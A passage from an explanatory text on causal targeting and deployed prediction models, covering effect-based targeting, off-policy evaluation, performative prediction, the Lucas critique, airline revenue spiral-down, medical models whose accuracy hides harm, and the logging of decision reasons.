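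In a second case from Inoue's review, the US state of Oregon used a lottery to offer low-income residents Medicaid, a public health insurance programme. The insurance had no clear effect on blood pressure on average, but an analysis using a causal forest found an improvement among people who had previously spent little or nothing on healthcare. The benefit for depression was largest among older people who already had serious physical or mental health problems. A government that could insure only some applicants would therefore choose different people depending on which outcome it wanted to improve.

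### Profit, need and whose gain counts

Effect targeting maximises the total gain in one outcome and counts every person's gain equally. A company may not want this, because some customers are worth more than others. Suppose a retention offer is a gift costing €10, and a saved customer is worth €800 in group A and €60 in group B. If 1,000 gifts to each group save 20 customers in A and 100 in B, the gifts to A earn 20 × €800 − €10,000 = €6,000 and the gifts to B lose €4,000. Lemmens and Gupta (2020), in *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits*, train their model to predict how much an offer changes the profit from each customer, then use it to rank customers and choose how many offers to send.

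A government may want to put the worst-off first. Athey and colleagues point to work in development economics by Johannes Haushofer and others, who contrast targeting by "impact" with targeting by "deprivation". Suppose a business grant would raise a poor family's yearly income from €500 to €600 and a better-off family's from €2,000 to €2,250. The better-off family gains 2.5 times as much money. But if an extra euro is worth four times as much to a family with a quarter of the income, as economists often assume, the poor family should get the grant. The general rule is to rank people by

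(weight on a person's gain) × (estimated effect) − (cost),

where the weight is the customer's value for a company and reflects need for a government. No data can determine how much weight need should have. An estimate of the effect does show how much total income the government would give up by choosing the poor family, which is €150 here.

As with the homelessness subsidy in Los Angeles, a programme can choose recipients by need alone when the effect of the help is already known. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) studies cash transfers based on each household's predicted consumption. Assuming that its other income stays the same, a household given €100 can consume €100 more, so the programme only has to predict who is poor. This assumption seems slightly pessimistic, because reviews find that cash transfers tend to increase people's earnings from other sources.

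Effect targeting also becomes less useful when a programme has several aims. *Cash versus Kind* (2021) used causal forests to compare a child nutrition programme in Rwanda with giving families cash. Some families seemed to do better with cash and others with the programme, but which option was better for a family on one outcome did little to predict which was better on another. Choosing the best option for each family would therefore help an agency with a single narrow goal, but would bring only modest gains in overall welfare.

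If a group has great need but gains little from a treatment, it may need a different one. Athey and colleagues suggest using effect estimates to find such groups and design better treatments for them. For students who have dropped out, that might be a conversation about returning to college instead of another text message.

### Measuring a rule on held-out data

An organisation can compare targeting rules before adopting one if it has run a randomised pilot.

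1. Include all kinds of people in the pilot. Ascarza notes that companies usually test retention offers only on high-risk customers, and such a test could never have shown the phone company that group B responds best.
2. Decide on the outcome, the weights and the cost before looking at the results.
3. Set aside part of the data and use the rest to train the models. Athey and colleagues instead used ten folds, as in double machine learning, so that no student was ranked by a model trained on that student's own record.
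4. Choose the rules to compare, including random selection and rankings by predicted outcome in both directions.
5. Estimate the average outcome under each rule on the held-out data, at the same budget.

For the last step, let T be 1 for people who were treated in the pilot and 0 for the others, p the chance of treatment in the pilot, and π(X) the rule's decision, also 1 or 0. The average outcome if everyone followed the rule is the average of

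π(X) × (T / p) × Y + (1 − π(X)) × ((1 − T) / (1 − p)) × Y.

The mayonnaise study used the same weighting to compare pricing policies. Suppose the phone company holds out 1,000 customers from each group, a random half of whom got an offer in the pilot. Each customer whose treatment matches what the rule would assign then counts twice.

| Rule | Leavers in group A | Leavers in group B | Leavers in group C | Total out of 3,000 |
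|---|---|---|---|---|
| No offers | 2 × 400 | 2 × 250 | 2 × 100 | 1,500 |
| Offers to group A | 2 × 390 | 2 × 250 | 2 × 100 | 1,480 |
| Offers to group B | 2 × 400 | 2 × 200 | 2 × 100 | 1,400 |
| Offers to everyone | 2 × 390 | 2 × 200 | 2 × 115 | 1,410 |

Offers to group B save 80 more customers than offers to group A, but the standard error of that difference is about 41, so the 95% interval runs from almost zero to about 160. A test with 3,000 held-out customers can only just detect a difference this large. The intervals for the financial-aid rules were 17 points wide even with more than 25,000 students.

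The company should not measure a group's gain on the same data it used to choose the group. The group that looks most responsive may look that way partly by chance, so its measured gain would be too large, as with the hotel's groups of similar nights.

Repeating the calculation for different budgets gives a curve of the total gain against the share of people treated. The company should stop where treating a few more people adds less than it costs. If two rules perform about equally well, the simpler one is easier to run and explain. Inoue's review describes simplifying a complex model by fitting a small decision tree to its estimated effects, using only thresholds that doctors already use, such as being over 65. The simplified rule needs its own test on held-out data, because it will choose some different people than the complex model would.

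Companies that run many campaigns can also learn from how the same customers responded to earlier random offers. Ebbes, Ascarza and Netzer (2026) found that about 80% of the gains from this kind of targeting came from customers' underlying responsiveness rather than from characteristics a company can observe. If a college sends one reminder a year, most of its students would leave before it had built up such a history.

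## Using a model whose decisions change the data

Suppose the phone company sends its retention offer to everyone in group B. Next year's records will show that 40% of the group left, though 50% would have left without the offer. An analyst who retrains a risk model on those records will underestimate the group's risk of leaving without the offer. The analyst also won't be able to tell from the records whether the offer still works, because everyone in group B received it. The same problems arise wherever a model guides decisions and its developers train the next version on the results.

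### Forecasts that change the outcome

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it forecasts. Its example is a bank that charges more interest to applicants it expects to default, which makes them more likely to default. Acting on a prediction can also make it wrong. The survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a traffic app that reports a quiet road, which leads drivers to fill it.

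Suppose 10% of a group of borrowers would default at the standard interest rate. The bank raises the rate in line with its forecast, and each percentage point of forecast risk adds half a point to the true risk:

true default rate = 10% + 0.5 × forecast.

The bank trained the first model on loans at the standard rate, so it forecasts that 10% of borrowers will default, but 15% do. The bank retrains the model, which now forecasts 15%, and 17.5% default. With further retraining, the forecasts rise towards 20%, where they match the outcomes. Half of the defaults then happen because of the forecast, but the bank couldn't tell this from its new records.

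Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model back. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ, which is the distribution under do(θ). The performative risk of the model is its average error on that data:

PR(θ) = E[error of model θ], with cases drawn from D(θ).

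A performatively optimal model has the smallest possible performative risk, but a stable model need not be optimal. At the bank's stable forecast of 20%, the average squared error is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the bank forecast that nobody would default, only 10% would, and the error would be 0.10. This forecast lowers the error by changing how many people default, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering, as opposed to learning. Squared error does not measure the bank's profit or the harm to borrowers, so even an optimal forecast may be a poor guide to what interest to charge.

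Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles on a stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the error measure is suitably curved. For the bank, this means each point of forecast risk must add less than one point of true risk. If it added 1.2 points, the forecasts would climb until everyone defaulted. Even when retraining settles, the resulting model can be a poor one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) discusses an example in which retraining converges to the model with the largest performative risk.

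### Lucas's argument about policy

Economists faced a version of this problem in the 1970s, when governments used large statistical models to forecast the economy and compare policies. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), accepted that the models forecast well in the short run but argued that this success was unrelated to their value for judging policies. Firms and households base their decisions partly on what they expect the government to do, so an equation that describes their behaviour under one policy will change when the policy does.

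One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Earlier research had estimated its effect as if firms believed that each change in the credit was permanent. But governments wanted to use the credit temporarily, to bring investment forward in a recession, and a firm that expects the credit to disappear next year has a much stronger reason to buy now. In Lucas's model, the extra capital that firms want when the credit comes on is proportional to

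1 + r + (q − p) × (1 − d),

where r is the yearly cost of capital, d is the yearly rate at which equipment wears out, q is the chance that a credit now off will be on next year, and p is the chance that a credit now on will stay on. Lucas used r = 0.14 and d = 0.15. For a credit that firms think will last for ever once it starts, q is 0 and p is 1, which gives 0.29. For one that is typically off for five years and on for one, q is 0.2 and p is 0, which gives 1.31. The same credit is about 4.5 times as powerful under the second policy.

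Lucas applied the argument to the Phillips curve, the observed tendency of output to be higher and unemployment lower when inflation is high. Suppose output rises by 0.5% for each percentage point of inflation above what firms expected. While firms expect 2%, recorded output will be 1% higher in years with 4% inflation than in years with 2%. If the government then holds inflation at 4%, firms will come to expect it, and the extra output will disappear.

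Lucas's point is that a change in policy can change how people respond. When the hotel charged €150 every night, the mixture of nights at that price changed, but a quiet night still sold 20 rooms. If the hotel instead discounted rooms every Tuesday, guests would learn to wait for Tuesdays, so even a perfectly randomised test of occasional discounts would give the wrong estimate for regular ones. Lucas concluded that economists can only hope to forecast the effects of policies that follow rules people know and understand.

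*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes performative prediction as central to Lucas's critique. The machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that modelling how a system changes over time does not solve the problem, because the models Lucas criticised already did so.

### An airline that keeps lowering its own forecasts

Airlines sell similar seats at different fares and hold some back, or protect them, for passengers who will pay more. The usual method, Littlewood's rule, protects a seat as long as the chance of selling it at the high fare is greater than the low fare divided by the high fare. With fares of €100 and €300, that threshold is one third. The rule requires a forecast of high-fare demand, which airlines usually base on past high-fare sales. Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2006), in *Models of the Spiral-Down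 Effect in Revenue Management*, showed how this can go wrong if some passengers would pay the high fare but buy a cheap ticket when they can.

Take a flight with 100 seats and the same 110 potential passengers every week:

- 50 will pay only €100.
- 50 are flexible. They buy a €100 ticket if there is one and otherwise pay €300.
- 10 business travellers buy only the €300 ticket, and they book last.

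The first two groups book alternately, so half of all cheap tickets go to flexible passengers. High-fare sales are therefore 60 minus half the number of cheap tickets. The airline starts by protecting 84 seats. After each flight, it uses the number of high-fare tickets sold as its forecast of high-fare demand on the next one. Demand never varies, so under Littlewood's rule the airline protects exactly that many seats.

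| Flight | Seats protected | Cheap tickets sold | High-fare tickets sold | Protected seats left empty | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 16 | 52 | 32 | €17,200 |
| 2 | 52 | 48 | 36 | 16 | €15,600 |
| 3 | 36 | 64 | 28 | 8 | €14,800 |
| 4 | 28 | 72 | 24 | 4 | €14,400 |
| 5 | 24 | 76 | 22 | 2 | €14,200 |
| Eventually | 20 | 80 | 20 | 0 | €14,000 |

After the first flight, the manager sees 32 empty seats and releases them at the low fare. Half of the new cheap tickets go to people who had been paying €300, so high-fare sales fall and the next forecast is lower still. The forecast error, the number of protected seats left empty, halves on every flight. By the end the forecasts are exactly right and the plane is full, but revenue has fallen by 19%. The airline would do best to sell no cheap tickets. Each one brings in €100 but has an even chance of replacing a €300 sale, so it costs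 the airline an average of €150 in high-fare revenue. Sixty passengers at €300 would bring in €18,000, with 40 seats empty.

In an earlier version of the paper, Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004) simulate a flight with random demand, 100 seats and fares of 1 and 0.7. The best policy is to protect 95 seats. A manager who overlooked the flexible passengers would protect 70 if they never updated the forecast. If they kept updating it from sales, they would end up protecting none, which is the worst possible level and would lose roughly a quarter of the maximum revenue.

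Kleywegt and colleagues also consider a manager who counts the customers the airline turned away once the flight was full. This doesn't solve the problem, because the manager still doesn't count the flexible passengers who bought cheap tickets as high-fare demand.

### Medical models that do harm and stay accurate

A hospital that monitors only a model's accuracy can miss serious harm to patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a hospital that used to treat everyone decides to treat only the patients likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment, even though their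 tumours are the ones that respond to it.

Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumours.

| | Alive after six months, everyone treated | Alive after six months, model in use |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Fast-growing tumour | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The model has caused 20 patients to die within six months, yet its AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients, has risen. The paper's proof generalises this result. It assumes one yes-or-no characteristic, an old policy that treated everyone or no one, and an unchanged mixture of patients. The new policy then changes the treatment of only one group. If this worsens outcomes in the group that already had the worse forecast, the gap between the two groups' outcomes widens, and the model distinguishes survivors from others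 more easily. The proof does not depend on the model's accuracy on the old records, so excellent results in a validation study do not rule out this harm.

A change in AUC can mean harm or benefit, depending on the old policy and on whom the model selects for treatment:

| Whom the model selects | Old policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |
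| High-risk patients | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with the best outlook | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with the best outlook | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |

The last row of the table shows the radiotherapy case. Hospitals rarely treated everyone or no one before using a model, and models use many characteristics, so the table does not directly give a particular hospital's result. But the problem can also occur under ordinary conditions. In simulations with treatments that help on average, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1. Doctors also use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer to avoid over-treating patients with a poor outlook.

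A useful warning model, by contrast, often looks worse after deployment. Suppose 100 patients have a 40% risk of a heart attack, another 100 have a 10% risk, and none are getting preventive treatment. The model has an AUC of 0.70. Doctors then start treating everyone whose forecast is above 20%, which cuts the first group's risk to 10% and prevents 30 heart attacks. Both groups now have the same risk, so the AUC falls to 0.50, no better than chance, and the 40% forecast is four times the actual risk. If a hospital withdrew the model for poor accuracy, those 30 heart attacks would no longer be prevented.

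Retraining is just as bad, because the new model learns that the first group's risk is 10%, doctors stop treating the group, the risk returns to 40%, and the next model starts the cycle again. In 1954, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that a published forecast can come true if the outcome responds to it continuously. Here the response jumps at 20%, so no forecast for the first group can come true. A forecast above 20% leads to a risk of 10%, while any other forecast leads to a risk of 40%.

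Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model whose forecasts match the outcomes both before and after deployment has not helped anyone, because it either changed no treatments or changed them only where treatment has no effect. They point out that American and European regulators nevertheless focus on predictive performance in their guidance on monitoring medical models.

### Evaluating the model as an intervention

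A forecast affects an outcome only if somebody does something differently because of it. Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, therefore recommend evaluating a deployed system as a change of policy, by measuring whether it changed decisions and whether those decisions changed outcomes. The evidence they collect is mixed:

- The Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospitals about a life-threatening reaction to infection, had a reported AUC above 0.80. In an outside evaluation it missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised many false alarms.
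- Developers of tools that predict reoffending report accuracy of 65–70%, but it remains unclear whether the tools reduce detention while keeping the public safe.
- Some sites that use early-warning systems for school dropout report much better graduation rates, while others have found weak effects or none.

The sepsis result is hard to interpret because, as Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention, the low accuracy could partly reflect successful treatment. The false alarms are a problem either way, because nurses who get too many start to ignore them.

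Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, which ran from 2012 to 2023, is the best-studied of the school systems. It used more than 40 characteristics to estimate each middle school student's risk of not graduating on time. Twice a year, schools received a list that labeled each student green, yellow or red (Route Fifty, *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin's racially inequitable dropout algorithm*, 2023). *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system with almost ten years of data. Raji and colleagues count it among the cases with weak or no effects on students' success.

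Liu and colleagues report that the state gave schools no guidance on how to act on the labels and kept no systematic record of what they did. This makes a weak effect difficult to explain. The effect of a label on graduation is roughly

(change in the share of students who get help) × (effect of the help).

If a red label raises the share of students who see a counsellor by 10 points, and counselling raises those students' chance of graduating by 10 points, the label raises the graduation rate by 1 point. The effect is the same if the label raises the share who see a counsellor by 50 points and counselling raises their chance of graduating by 2 points. The state cannot tell these cases apart from graduation rates alone, but it should respond to them differently. In the first case it should get schools to act on the labels, and in the second it should find better help for students.

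Perdomo and Britton's team also questioned whether the state needed individual scores. Dropout in Wisconsin depends heavily on which school a student attends, so the state could direct help to schools instead. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that data on whole schools or districts were just as reliable for finding likely dropouts and much more useful for improving graduation. In the study's 2025 conference version, the team argues that this holds even if the individual predictions are very accurate and effective help exists.

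Suppose tutoring prevents one in five dropouts, and the state can afford 200 places. If the state uses individual scores to choose 200 students with an average risk of 35%, tutoring them prevents 14 dropouts. Tutoring 200 students chosen at random from a school with a 30% dropout rate prevents 12. The state could close the gap with 34 more places at that school, which might cost less than running a statewide scoring system. Individual scores would help more where risk varies widely within schools.

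### Randomising who is scored, or some of the prices

A model gives identical scores to students with identical records, so overlap fails because no student labelled red has an unlabelled counterpart with the same record. Analysts can compare students just above and below the cutoff, as with Uber's rounded fares, but this estimates the effect only near the cutoff. Comparing outcomes before and after the launch mixes the system's effect with everything else that changed.

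The most reliable remedy is to show the scores for a random half of cases, or to a random half of decision makers. For medical models, Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer the second design, a cluster-randomised trial. A doctor who sees scores for only some patients may start treating similar patients without scores the same way, which would hide the effect of showing the scores.

Randomising doctors rather than patients gives less precise estimates, because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes. Suppose 20 doctors see 50 patients each, and the correlation between the outcomes of one doctor's patients is 0.05. The standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, so the 1,000 patients provide as much information as about 290 independent ones.

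Withholding a useful model also harms people. If the heart-attack model identified 1,000 high-risk patients and the hospital hid the scores of a random tenth of them, 40 of those 100 would have a heart attack instead of 10. The hospital should run such a trial before it introduces the model everywhere, while nobody knows whether it helps.

Randomising a few prices is much cheaper. The shop with a unit cost of €10, an elasticity of −2 and a profit of €1,000 at the best price of €20 would make about €988 at €18 and €992 at €22. Using those two prices in a random tenth of store-weeks costs about 0.1% of total profit and gives the shop new price changes that demand did not cause. The analyst has to estimate the effect from the random store-weeks alone, because pooling them with the others would bring the confounding back.

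The airline could escape its spiral in the same way, by protecting 84 seats on some flights and 52 on others, chosen at random. It would sell 52 high-fare tickets on each flight of the first kind and 36 on each of the second. The 32 extra cheap tickets on the second kind would bring in €3,200 but lose 16 high-fare sales worth €4,800, so the manager could see that releasing the seats is a mistake without knowing which passengers are flexible.

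### Predicting the outcome under each action

A model that forecasts the outcome under each possible action doesn't become wrong merely because people act on it. The first group's untreated risk of a heart attack is still 40% after doctors start treating it. In medicine this is called prediction under intervention. Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, developed such models to predict heart attacks and strokes, using the records of 4 million people in the UK.

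Their example is Jane, who is 65 and has type 2 diabetes and a systolic blood pressure of 140. The table gives her estimated ten-year risk with and without blood pressure drugs, both today and three months after she starts taking them, when her pressure has fallen to 120.

| Model | Today: with drugs | Today: without | Three months later: with drugs | Three months later: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
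| Ordinary forecast | 17.68% | 15.32% | | |
| Drug effect fixed at a value from earlier research | 12.79% | 17.25% | 11.05% | 14.96% |
| Same, using blood pressure from before the drugs | 13.01% | 17.54% | 13.01% | 17.54% |

The ordinary model makes the drugs look harmful, presumably because doctors prescribe them to people at higher risk. Holding the drug effect fixed corrects this at the first visit. At the second visit, the model counts the benefit twice, once because Jane takes the drugs and again because they lowered her blood pressure. Using her earlier blood pressure removes the double counting.

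Another version covers several actions by estimating how each one changes blood pressure, weight and cholesterol. It puts Jane's risk at 16.88% if she changes nothing, 12.64% with statins, 10.74% if drugs lower her blood pressure to 120, and 6.22% if she brings all three to healthy levels.

Besides records, this approach needs a correct causal diagram and the effect of each action, taken from research on comparable patients. The model also needs blood pressure from before treatment, which was missing for 45% of the men who were not taking the drugs at their first visit, so the researchers had to impute it.

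Checking the model is even harder. Sperrin and colleagues compared its forecasts with outcomes that they had partly constructed using the assumed drug effects, so good agreement cannot confirm those effects. When they tried to estimate the effects from the records, the estimates had the opposite sign, which suggests confounding by factors that were not recorded. A trial of the drugs is still the only firm basis for the numbers in Jane's table.

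### Recording why each decision was made

Most methods for estimating effects from past records depend on knowing how people made the decisions. An organisation can record this at the time, but can't reconstruct it years later.

| What to record | What it allows an analyst to do |
|---|---|
| The forecast, the model version and whether the decision maker saw it | Compare cases that had a score with cases that did not |
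| The options available and the one chosen | Separate a score nobody acted on from help that did not work |
| The reason for the choice, especially when it overrides the model | Adjust for information that the other records leave out |
| Whether a random draw set the decision, and with what probability | Weight the cases to estimate how another rule would have done |
| The outcome, including for people who got nothing | Estimate what would have happened without the action |

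Organisations often record these facts in separate places or not at all. Raji and colleagues note that New York City publishes detailed evaluations of its pretrial risk tool but not how release decisions change with its scores. Merging the data takes work, and it creates privacy risks because one file then holds a person's history, score, treatment and outcome.

Staff time is the largest regular cost of recording caseworkers' reasons. At one minute per note, an agency that handles 50,000 cases a year would spend about 830 hours on notes, roughly half of one full-time job. Software that sets prices can log its inputs at almost no cost, but a caseworker's reasons are harder to capture. Under time pressure, people pick the first option on a menu, and they may leave out reasons that would embarrass them, such as a dislike of the applicant. An agency can test the notes by giving a second caseworker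 a sample of cases with the first caseworker's reasons but not the decisions, then counting how often the second makes the same choice.
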